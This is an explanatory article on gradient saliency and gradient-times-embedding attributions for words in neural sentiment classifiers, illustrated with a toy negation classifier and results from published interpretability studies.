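# Gradient and Taylor attributions for words in sentiment classifiers, and how they behave when the text or the label is changed

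## Background: word vectors, class scores and attributions

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text, usually as "positive" or "negative", according to the opinion the text expresses. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose output does not show which words led to the label. Attribution methods try to identify those words afterwards by giving each word of the input a number meant to measure how much it mattered to one prediction. Gradient methods use calculus to measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the vector that represents a word, then use the result to estimate the effect of a large change, such as deleting the word. Anyone who can run the classifier can check the estimate by making the large change and comparing the outputs.

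### From words to class scores

A network computes with numbers, so each word first becomes a list of numbers, called its vector or embedding. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, keep the vectors in a matrix with one column for each word in the vocabulary, and look up a word's column to get its vector. The entries start as small random values, and training adjusts them along with the network's other parameters.

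Vectors can express how close words are in meaning as distance or angle. In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) give this as their reason for preferring vectors to numbering the words, since word 4,012 in a list is no closer in meaning to word 4,013 than to word 9. Closeness in topic is not enough for sentiment. When they learned vectors only from which words occur together, "wonderful" was near "amazing", but the vectors did not capture that both are at the opposite end of a scale from "terrible" and "awful". They therefore also trained the vectors to predict the star ratings of reviews. The nearest neighbours of "lackluster" then became "lame", "laughable", "unimaginative", "uninspired" and "awful".

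The network's layers then combine the word vectors into a representation of the whole text. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes a small network typical of its time. It gives each of the 20,000 words in its vocabulary a vector of 50 numbers. A bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text in both directions and updates a running state at every word, turns these into new vectors that depend on context. The network keeps the largest value of each vector component across the text, which gives a list of the same length for every review, and two further layers turn that list into the output. Larger networks such as BERT, which learn from a great deal of general text before anyone trains them on reviews, also turn word vectors into class scores and differ mostly in the layers between.

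A class score, or logit, is the network's raw output for one class. It can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters:

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−f), where f = score(positive) − score(negative)

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. The curve flattens towards both ends, so at f = 5 a small rise in the score raises the probability by less than a hundredth as much. The gradients of the score and the probability can therefore have quite different magnitudes for the same text. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) differentiates the score before softmax, while *Post-hoc Interpretability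 for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) differentiates the probability. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) has textbook chapters on classification, embeddings and neural networks.

Two datasets of film reviews appear often in this literature. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, by Socher and colleagues, holds 11,855 sentences from reviews, with human ratings for their 215,154 phrases. Its two-class version drops the neutral sentences. The split described in *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets* (2017) has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. *GLUE* (2018), a suite of language-understanding tests, calls the two-class task SST-2. The IMDb dataset, which Maas and colleagues gathered from the Internet Movie Database, holds 25,000 whole reviews for training and 25,000 for testing,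 all of them "highly polar" according to Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page.

### Gradients and the first-order Taylor expansion

The gradient of a function at a point is the list of its partial derivatives at that point. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes as one input increases and the others stay fixed. For a ten-word text with 50-dimensional vectors, the gradient of the class score has 500 entries, 50 for each word. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes them all in one backward pass. This is much of the appeal of gradient methods, since testing the ten words by deleting each in turn takes ten more runs of the classifier.

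A gradient describes slopes, and the first-order Taylor expansion turns slopes into predictions:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · d

Here x is the input, d is the change to it and ∇f(x) is the gradient at x. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If f is linear, the prediction is exact for a change of any size. Otherwise it is accurate for small changes but may be inaccurate for large ones.

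The function g(x, y) = xy has value 6 and gradient (2, 3) at the point (3, 2). For the small step (0.1, −0.1), the first-order Taylor expansion gives 6 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 5.9, and the true value is 3.1 × 1.9 = 5.89. For the large step (−3, −2), which takes both inputs to zero, the expansion gives 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, but the true value is 0. The expansion omits the product of the changes in x and y, which is −0.01 for the small step and 6 for the large one.

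This matters more for text than for images, because one can brighten a pixel by one per cent, but no word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "bad". Sun and colleagues say this discreteness is why methods from computer vision do not carry over easily to language. Every edit to a text is a jump from one vector to another, while the gradient is informative only very close to the starting point.

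### What an attribution is for

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a vector that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the input features. For a sentiment classifier, the features are words, so an attribution has one number per word. It also depends on a target class, whose score the method differentiates. The target is usually the predicted or true class, but Madsen and colleagues note that users can choose any class with most methods.

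In the example above, the gradient has 50 numbers for each word, and a method has to reduce them to one score. It can take the gradient's overall magnitude or its dot product with the word's vector, and the two scores have rather different meanings.

Before releasing a model, a developer may use attributions to look for words that should not matter, such as an actor's name. After a harmful decision, someone may have to use them to explain how the model reached it. Researchers use them to form hypotheses about what a network has learned. These uses all concern the model, and an attribution is evidence about the film, or about how English conveys approval, only to the extent that the model captures those things correctly.

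The methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that users rarely see, such as what input counts as the absence of a feature. They also warn against reading an attribution as a causal effect, meaning the change in the prediction if someone intervened on the feature. The warning is fair, but most users have the causal reading in mind when they ask which words mattered, and it is the reading that experiments can test.

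### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a classifier labels the review "a horror film with a tedious plot" as negative because of the word "horror", since horror films got poor reviews in its training data, and "tedious" has almost no effect on its score. This is plausible, since Kaushik and colleagues found "horror" among the top negative predictors of linear classifiers trained on IMDb reviews. An accurate attribution gives the largest number to "horror", and a developer needs to see that the classifier relies on this word. Most readers would find an attribution that favors "tedious" more convincing, because "tedious" expresses the complaint, while "horror" only names a genre that some people like.

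The attribution that favours "tedious" is plausible, meaning it agrees with what people find important in the text. The one that favours "horror" is faithful, meaning it reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, whether or not the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

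Asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot establish faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg remark, raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people at a task cannot establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Researchers now mostly accept this. For instance, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) leaves out plausibility, calling it inherently subjective.

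Faithfulness has been harder to define precisely than to distinguish from plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that any given explanation method will fail on some input, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, which may vary with the model, task and type of input. For example, a method might work well enough for film reviews but badly for question answering.

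*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most treatments still define faithfulness informally or through particular tests, and offers a definition that can be checked. An attribution is faithful relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance if it meets two conditions. Its scores must predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the interventions must be valid. For example, if the test replaces words with a mask token, the model must have been trained on masked text. The paper concludes that gradient methods fail the first condition, because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes and the changes people make are larger. This is too broad, since on a linear model the Taylor estimate is exact for changes of any size. The definition is still useful, because it requires one to specify which changes an attribution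 should predict.

### Four changes

If a classifier labels the text "the film is good" positive, one can remove "good" and run the classifier on "the film is", or replace "good" with some kind of blank. The resulting text may be unlike anything in the training data, and it may have no true sentiment.

Replacing a word, such as "good" with "bad" or "long", usually keeps the sentence grammatical. The effect on the class score depends on both the old word and the new one, but an attribution computed on the original text has no value for the new word.

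Flipping the explained label means computing attributions for a class the model did not predict, such as the negative class for a review it classifies as positive. The model's input and output stay the same.

Finally, a person can rewrite the text so that its true label flips. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to edit IMDb reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker turned a "highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating" thriller into a "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing" one. Such an edit often changes several words, and only running the model on the new text shows whether its prediction follows the true label. People loosely use "flipping the label" for both this and a change of target class, but only the rewrite gives the model a new text.

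### A toy classifier

Real networks have too many parameters to follow by hand. The following classifier has almost none, and it still handles negation. Each word has a vector with two entries, (s, n), where s carries sentiment and n carries negation:

- good = (2, 0)
- bad = (−2, 0)
- not = (0, 1)
- every other word = (0, 0)

Let S be the sum of the first entries over the whole text and N the sum of the second entries. The score is

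f = S(1 − 2N)

and a positive f means positive sentiment. Without "not" in the text, N is 0 and the score is just S. A single "not" makes the bracket −1 and reverses the sign.

| Text | S | N | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| the film is good | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| the film is not good | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| the film is bad | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| the film is not bad | −2 | 1 | 2 |

This table depends on the product of S and N, so a classifier that only adds up a fixed weight for each word cannot reproduce it. Suppose "good" has a positive weight g, "bad" has a negative weight b, "not" has weight w, and the neutral words have weight zero. To make "not good" negative, w must be less than −g and therefore negative, but to make "not bad" positive, w must be greater than −b and therefore positive. Socher and colleagues built their Treebank partly because models that ignore word order had stalled on such cases, with accuracy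 on single sentences staying at about 80 per cent for several years. Their own network, which multiplies vectors as it combines phrases, reached 85.4 per cent in 2013.

The toy classifier also ignores word order and is easy to fool. It gives "good, not long" a score of −2, since "not" reverses everything in the text regardless of its position. Two negations don't cancel, so "not not good", with N = 2, scores −6. But the formula accepts any pair of numbers as a word's vector, including pairs that don't correspond to any word, so the score has a derivative with respect to every entry.

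## Gradient magnitude as a measure of sensitivity

The gradient of the target class's score with respect to a word's vector has one entry for each dimension. The simplest way to reduce these entries to one number is to take the gradient's overall magnitude and ignore its direction. This number is the word's saliency.

The method came to text from image classification. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and measured each pixel's importance by the size of its weight. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but its first-order Taylor expansion at a given image is linear, with the entries of the gradient as weights. A small change to a pixel with a large entry changes the score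 a lot.

Gradient magnitude has a weakness even in the linear case. A pixel with value 0 adds nothing to the weighted sum, but gradient magnitude ranks it as high as a bright pixel with the same weight.

### Combining the dimensions of a word's vector

There are four common ways to combine a word's gradient entries into one number. The table applies them to two made-up words with gradients (3, 3) and (5, 0).

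| Norm | How to compute it | (3, 3) | (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | add the absolute values | 6 | 5 |
| L2 | square, add, take the square root | 4.24 | 5 |
| Squared L2 | square and add | 18 | 25 |
| Maximum | take the largest absolute value | 3 | 5 |

Each norm measures the score's sensitivity to a different kind of small change in the word's vector. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the score can change as the vector moves a short distance in any direction. The L1 norm is the rate when every dimension moves by the same small amount, each in whichever direction raises the score. The maximum is the rate when only the most responsive dimension moves. The L1 norm therefore gives more weight to a word whose gradient is spread evenly across dimensions, while the L2 norm and the maximum give more weight to one whose gradient is concentrated in a single dimension.

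A modest argument for L2 is that the L2 norms stay the same if all the word vectors are rotated and the next layer undoes the rotation. Doing this leaves the network's scores exactly the same, but it alters the L1 norms and the maxima.

Squaring the L2 norm keeps the words in the same order but increases the relative differences between their scores, so a word with twice the norm gets four times the score. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) note that squaring makes no difference when they delete words in order of their scores, but it did matter when they used the scores as weights for averaging a document's word vectors. The squared scores have the advantage of summing to the squared norm of the whole gradient, though Arras and colleagues point out that this total is not directly related to the amount of evidence for the class.

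Papers report the gradient's magnitude in different ways. Simonyan and colleagues took the maximum over a pixel's colour channels. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to sentiment classifiers and plotted the absolute value for each dimension separately. The choice between the L1 and L2 norms seems to matter little. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) planted special tokens that decided the label and checked whether attributions ranked them first, and the two norms did about equally well in nearly every case.

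It also did not matter whether they differentiated the class score or the probability. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by p(1 − p), which is the same for every word in a text, so the ranking of words cannot change. With more than two classes, the ranking can change, because a class also becomes more probable when the scores of the other classes fall.

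All four norms discard each entry's sign, which shows whether increasing that dimension would raise or lower the class score. Averaging the signed entries instead lets them cancel, so a word with gradient (3, −3) gets 0 although the score responds strongly to both dimensions. The signed average measures the response to raising every dimension by the same amount, and that direction has no particular meaning in a trained set of vectors. In the experiment by Bastings and colleagues on a BERT model trained on SST-2, both norms tested ranked a single planted token first in 99 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for the signed average of the class score's gradient.

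The terminology is inconsistent. Arras and colleagues call the gradient's squared norm "sensitivity analysis". Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, also use "sensitivity" for the gradient's magnitude, and reserve "saliency" for scores that take the word's vector into account.

### Five equal scores for "the film is not good"

The toy classifier's score is f = S(1 − 2N), where S is the sentiment total and N is the negation total. For "the film is not good", S is 2 and N is 1. The derivative with respect to any word's sentiment entry is 1 − 2N = −1, and with respect to any word's negation entry it is −2S = −4. Every word therefore has the gradient (−1, −4), whose L2 norm is √17, or about 4.12. All five words also tie under L1 (5), squared L2 (17) and the maximum norm (4).

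These numbers correctly measure sensitivity. If the vector for "the" changes from (0, 0) to (0, 0.01), N becomes 1.01 and the score falls from −2 to −2.04. Adding 0.01 to the negation entry of "not" or "good" has the same effect. But "the" contributes nothing to the score. Removing it leaves the score at −2, while removing "not" raises the score to 2. Saliency measures how much a small change to a word's vector would change the score, which can be quite different from how much the word contributed to it.

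The exact tie occurs because the classifier first adds up its word vectors. An LSTM treats words differently from the start, because it computes an input gate from the current word and its running state, and the gate multiplies what the word adds to that state. If the network has learned to close the gate on "of", a small change to the vector for "of" hardly affects the output, so its saliency is low. For this reason saliency often looks like a reasonable measure of importance on real networks, though it still measures the effect of a small change to a word's vector.

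### "I hate the movie"

Li and colleagues trained three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, all with 60-dimensional word vectors: a plain recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and updates its running state with one simple formula; an LSTM, whose gates control what enters and leaves the state; and a bidirectional LSTM. Their accuracies were 85.0, 87.0 and 87.8 per cent, respectively, when labelling sentences as positive or negative, and 42.9, 46.9 and 48.8 per cent with five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive".

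For a few sentences, Li and colleagues drew heatmaps with one row for each word and one column for each dimension. On "I hate the movie", all three networks had high saliency on "hate". The LSTM's heatmap was more concentrated on that word than the plain network's, and the bidirectional LSTM's showed almost no saliency on the other words. On "I hate the movie that I saw last night", all three predicted the right sentiment, and "hate" still stood out in the longer sentence. The plain network again had high saliency on words unrelated to sentiment. Li and colleagues suggest that the LSTMs' gates help them filter out irrelevant words.

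Their third sentence was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The plain network's saliency fell only on the second clause, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues ran it on "though the plot is interesting" alone, it confidently labelled the clause positive. The negative label must therefore have come from the first clause, whose words had the lower saliency. This means the network had not lost the information from the first clause by the end of the sentence, which one might have suspected because gradients in recurrent networks tend to shrink as they pass back through many steps.

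For the same sentence, the LSTM's saliency was mostly on the first clause, while the bidirectional LSTM's was on both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". The LSTM's heatmap alone would have given no reason to doubt the method.

Li and colleagues conclude that first derivatives only roughly approximate each word's contribution and may be inadequate in highly nonlinear cases. They do not identify the cause, but saturation, where the output is nearly flat, could be responsible. Their plain network uses the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Its value is 0 at 0 and 0.995 at 3, where its slope is about 0.01. If "hate" raises a unit's input from 0 to 3, the unit's output rises almost to its maximum, but a further small change to the embedding of "hate" has hardly any effect on it. More recently, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives an upper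 bound on the error of gradient-only estimates. The bound grows with the function's curvature and with the square of the size of the change.

Three hand-picked sentences, all built around the word "hate", cannot show how often this happens, but one example is enough to refute the assumption that words with low saliency did not matter. The example also weakens the earlier claim about filtering. The plain network's heatmaps looked worse because they highlighted words that people consider irrelevant, but if saliency can miss the clause that decided the label, it may also highlight words that the network barely used.

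### Words for and against the target class

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, took the bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had released and scored each word by the squared L2 norm of its gradient. They tested this score on the Treebank's 2,210 test sentences, where the model's five-class accuracy was 46.3 per cent. Their heatmaps explain the model's score for each sentence's true class.

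When the target class was "very negative", several positive words got comparatively high saliency, including "thrilling", in a complaint that a film is neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be, and "master", in "the master of disaster". When the target was "very positive", the word "difficult" also got comparatively high saliency, in "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre". Arras and colleagues take this as evidence that saliency does not clearly distinguish words that support the target class from words that contradict it.

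This is right, but "thrilling" is not a very clear example. Out of context it is praise, but after "neither" and "nor" it is part of the complaint, much as "good" helps to make "not good" negative in the toy classifier. We can't tell from the word's dictionary meaning whether it raised or lowered the network's "very negative" score. A better example is "must-see", in a very negative sentence about crossing a film off one's must-see list. The model wrongly labelled this sentence very positive, so a developer looking for the cause would want to know whether "must-see" lowered the "very negative" score. Its saliency is high, but it would be equally high if the word had raised that score.

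To find the words most relevant to "very positive", Arras and colleagues also computed saliency for that class on every test sentence, whatever its true label, and ranked the words. The top ten were "broken-down", "wall", "execution", "lackadaisical", "milestone", "unreality", "soldier", "mournfully", "insight" and "disorienting". The bottom ten were mostly function words such as "into", "that", "a" and "of". The top words have a strong meaning of some kind, but "broken-down" and "mournfully" are hardly evidence that a review is very positive. The saliency scores still make sense as sensitivities, because the classifier's "very positive" score may well respond strongly to changes in a word like "mournfully".

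Another problem with such a list is that it compares words from different sentences. The toy classifier gives "the" a saliency of 4.12 in "the film is good" and 1 in "the film is long", although the word contributes nothing to either score. The second value is lower because S is 0, so a small amount of negation would have nothing to reverse. A word can therefore rank high across a dataset partly because it appeared in a sentence whose score was sensitive to small changes in the input.

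The missing sign causes the same problem outside sentiment classification. Arras and colleagues (2016) classified newsgroup posts by topic. The word "ride" had some saliency even when the target was a topic other than motorcycles, while a signed method marked it as strong evidence against that topic. Still, deleting the most salient words reduced the classifier's accuracy faster than deleting random ones, so the scores carried some information about which words mattered.

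### Which question saliency answers

Defenders of saliency can accept all of this. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) uses the example of a network that detects cars. Gradient magnitudes show what would make an image more or less of a car. They don't explain what makes it a car, which is the more basic question. On this view, saliency correctly measures sensitivity, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of contribution.

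*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution with two investments. After ten years, each dollar in the first becomes $1.05 and each dollar in the second becomes $10. Someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which correctly shows that the next dollar should go into the second. But the first investment contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000. Ranking the investments by gradient therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by contribution, even though the model is linear and the gradient describes it perfectly.

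*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues that one set of scores cannot, in general, serve both purposes. Even a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, so D numbers cannot fully describe it.

An argument in favour of the gradient comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It concerns methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, such as the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for reasonably rich classes of models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to a small change in one feature. One reason is that the attributions also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the input. The plain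 gradient does not depend on a baseline, but they add that it may be unreliable for larger changes.

Tixier (2017), in *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP*, interprets the saliency maps of a film-review classifier as identifying the words that need to change least to change the class score most. This is the right reading of the gradient, and it makes saliency useful for judging how robust a network is to small errors in its vectors. Saliency is less useful for choosing which word to delete or replace, because a high value does not show that any actual word lies in the direction to which the score is sensitive.

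Gradient norms are still commonly used, often with the looser reading. A Google tutorial applies the L2 norm to text-generating models and says a larger score means more influence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the L1 norm as one of its comparison methods for measuring how much earlier tokens influence a language model's output. PAIR's *Salience Maps for Text*, a guide to Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, presents the L2 norm for text classifiers alongside three other methods and warns that all such methods are imperfect.

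Bastings and colleagues used the same tool on a BERT sentiment classifier and found a sentence in which the token "eastwood" had the highest L2 norm but the lowest score under two signed methods, one of which was the dot product of the gradient with the token's vector. They remark that a developer who suspected the model of relying on names would not know what to conclude. But the two gradient scores are compatible. The size of the dot product cannot exceed the gradient's L2 norm multiplied by the length of the token's vector, so a strongly negative product requires a large gradient, a long vector or both. A large norm does not determine whether the product is positive, negative or close to zero.

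## Gradient times embedding as an estimate of removing a word

Saliency does not use the vector of the word it scores, and it gave all five words of "the film is not good" the same value. Multiplying each word's gradient by its vector separates "not" and "good" from the rest. The product also predicts how far the class score would fall without the word, which anyone can check.

### Setting the word's vector to zero

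Let e be the vector of one word and g the gradient of the class score f with respect to that vector. To blank out the word, replace e with the zero vector. This changes the word's vector by −e and leaves the other words alone, so the first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(without the word) ≈ f(x) − g · e

and therefore

f(x) − f(without the word) ≈ g · e

The right-hand side is the word's gradient times its embedding. For a word with gradient (0.5, −1, 2) and embedding (2, 1, 1), it is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, so setting the embedding to zero should lower the score by about 2. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) explicitly describes this dot product as simulating the change in the model's confidence when the word is removed.

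*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that the true effect of zeroing one feature is the first-order term plus higher-order terms in that feature alone. The estimate omits the higher-order terms. Terms that combine changes in two features vanish because only one feature changes. The estimate can still reflect context such as negation, since g is the gradient with all the other words in place.

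Deleting a word moves the later words up one place, while zeroing its vector leaves a blank. The derivation above applies to zeroing. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) treats the two as separate methods.

### Differentiating with respect to the word itself

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived the same product in a different way. Training a network requires derivatives only as far back as the word vectors, which gives a list of numbers for each word. To get a single number per word, they also differentiated through the lookup that turns words into vectors.

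A one-hot vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, with 1 for the word it represents and 0 for all the others. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the vocabulary's word vectors, and let I be the matrix whose columns are the one-hot vectors of the words in a text. Then

X = W I

contains the text's word vectors, because multiplying W by a one-hot vector picks out one column of W. The lookup has become a matrix multiplication, which has a derivative.

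Suppose the i-th word of the text is word j in the vocabulary, with vector w_j. Raising the entry I_ji by a small amount t adds t times w_j to the vector at position i, and the score changes by about t times g_i · w_j. The derivative is therefore

∂f/∂I_ji = g_i · w_j

Since w_j is the vector of the word at that position, this is g · e again. The two derivations agree because lowering the entry from 1 to 0 is the same as shrinking the word's vector in a straight line to zero.

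This approach needs no choice of norm if one uses only the entry for the word actually in the text. The full one-hot gradient has an entry for every vocabulary word at every position, and Madsen and colleagues describe reducing these to one number with a norm. In the toy classifier, the entries at each position of "the film is not good" are −2 for "good", 2 for "bad", −4 for "not" and 0 for the rest. Their L2 norm is √24, or about 4.90, at every position, so all five words tie again.

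*Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) had already used the product to score whole sentences, but did not spell out the step from word vectors to words. The one-hot argument also covers sentences if we imagine a dictionary with a column for every possible sentence. We don't need to build this dictionary, because the derivative needs only the column for the sentence in question, which the network has already computed.

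### "The film is not good" again

The gradient for every word in this text is (−1, −4), and the score is −2. The table compares each word's gradient-times-embedding product with the effect of removing the word and rerunning the classifier.

| Word | Vector | Gradient times embedding | Score without the word | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, film, is | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| not | (0, 1) | −4 | 2 | −4 |
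| good | (2, 0) | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The estimates for removing a single word are exact, even though the classifier multiplies two totals and is not linear, because the score is linear in each word's vector when the other word stays in place. The score is −S with "not" in place and 2(1 − 2N) with "good" in place. The two products add up to −6, but removing both words changes the score by only 2 points, because "not" has nothing to reverse once "good" is gone.

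A positive product means the word raises the target class's score, so removing it should lower the score, and a negative product means the opposite. The target here is the positive class, and "good" gets −2 because it makes the text more negative when it follows "not".

The sign of the estimate describes a word's effect on the model's output, which may not match how a reader understands the word. Wallace and colleagues tested this with "terribly", which can strengthen praise, as in "terribly charismatic". They took positive reviews containing "great", replaced it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front. They then ranked the words in each of the 66 resulting examples from most negative (rank 1) to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 by gradient times embedding and 1.68 by actual removal.

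Wallace and colleagues count this as a failure of both methods to respect meaning in context, but it looks more like a failure of the classifier. If removing "terribly" makes the network more confident that a review is positive, then a negative attribution is faithful to the network, even if it seems implausible to a reader.

### Linear models

A linear bag-of-words classifier adds up a contribution from each word and ignores their order:

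f = b + u · e₁ + u · e₂ + … + u · eₙ

Here b is a constant and u is a fixed list of weights. The gradient with respect to every word's vector is u, whatever the text, so the product for word i is u · eᵢ. This is exactly the amount the score loses when the word is removed. Adding the products for any group of words gives the amount the score loses when the whole group is removed.

If the classifier averages the words instead of summing them, the product still gives the exact effect of setting a word's embedding to zero, but no longer that of deleting the word. Suppose "good" contributes 2 and "film" contributes 0, so "good film" has an average of 1. The product for "film" is 0, but deleting "film" raises the average to 2.

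Ancona and colleagues prove a more general result about five attribution methods, including gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion with a zero baseline. In a linear model, all five give the same attributions, and the attributions for any group of features add up to the effect of removing that group. None of the five has this property for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly.

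They also found a network that nearly meets the condition. For a thousand samples from each dataset, they removed random groups of features and correlated the change in the output with the sum of those features' attributions. On a very shallow network trained on IMDb reviews, all five methods agreed, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost all group sizes. They conclude that each word contributed to this network's output more or less independently of its context. Gradient times embedding can therefore look better on a simple sentiment classifier than it would on a model that handles negation.

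Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, warn that a heatmap suggests the model computes a weighted combination of words, which is misleading unless it does. Their example of models that do is networks that average their word vectors, but averaging does not guarantee this if nonlinear layers follow. The toy classifier begins by adding up its word vectors, yet the effect of "good" still depends on "not".

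### One backward pass instead of many runs

Like saliency, gradient times embedding requires one forward and one backward pass, plus a dot product for each word. Occlusion requires another run of the classifier for each word, because every blanked text is a new input.

The saving grows with the length of the text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, report average lengths of 19 tokens for Treebank sentences and 179 for IMDb reviews, so occlusion takes about 20 runs for a sentence and 180 for a review. But occlusion needs only the model's outputs, while computing the gradient requires access to its internals.

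Feng and colleagues used the product to find the least important word in a text, removed it and repeated. They report that this method selected the same words as an exhaustive search. They tested it on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, not on sentiment. Agreement about the least important word is also weak evidence that the estimates for the other words are the right size.

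People still use the method partly because it takes little compute. In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) computed the gradient-embedding products for 239 language models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, to compare how the models depend on their input. The computation took 18.5 hours on a server with eight graphics cards. Because the models split words into tokens differently, Wang and colleagues added up the token scores within each word. The Taylor estimate is linear in the change, so this sum is the estimate for blanking all of the word's tokens together, a justification that does not apply to adding up gradient norms.

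### How the product differs from saliency

A word with a large gradient has a product of zero if its vector is zero, like that of "the" in the toy classifier, or is at right angles to the gradient. For example, the gradient (4, 4) has an L2 norm of 5.66, but its product with the vector (1, −1) is 4 − 4 = 0. Conversely, a word with the small gradient (0.1, 0) and the long vector (30, 0) has a product of 3. If the gradient is exactly zero, the product is also zero.

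Poerner and colleagues compared the L2 norm of the class score's gradient with the product of gradient and embedding on Yelp reviews. They shuffled sentences from different reviews, joined them ten at a time, and had five networks classify the resulting documents as positive or negative. A method succeeded if its top word came from a review whose true label matched the network's prediction. The norm succeeded 61 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the network, compared with 66 to 70 per cent for a word chosen at random and 77 to 88 per cent for the product. Poerner and colleagues think the norm did poorly because it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

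The test is rough because a positive review can contain a negative sentence. The ranking also does not hold for every network. In experiments with planted tokens by Bastings and colleagues, the norms did much better than the product on BERT.

Madsen and colleagues mention the objection that multiplying by the input may make the explanation less faithful, because the input is not part of the model. This is more convincing for images than for text, because a pixel's brightness comes from the photograph, but a word's vector comes from the model's own embedding matrix, usually after training has adjusted it. The product also stays the same if one stretches or rotates all the word vectors and the next layer undoes the change, whereas the gradient's L2 norm stays the same only under rotation.

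Shifting the embeddings can change the product of gradient and embedding without changing the classifier's scores. Suppose we add (1, 0) to every word vector in the toy classifier, including those of neutral words, and the next step subtracts 1 from S for each word. Every text keeps its score, and deleting "the" still has no effect. But a zero vector now acts like a word with sentiment −1, and the product for "the" in "the film is not good" becomes −1, which is the effect of zeroing the word's vector rather than deleting the word. The product's accuracy as an estimate of deletion therefore depends on whether the network treats a zero vector as neutral, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

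### Variants

Many implementations multiply the gradient and the word's embedding entry by entry, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Adding up these products gives the dot product for the word. Wallace and colleagues call this dot product "Gradient", but other papers use that name for the norm, so the formula identifies the method more reliably than the name does.

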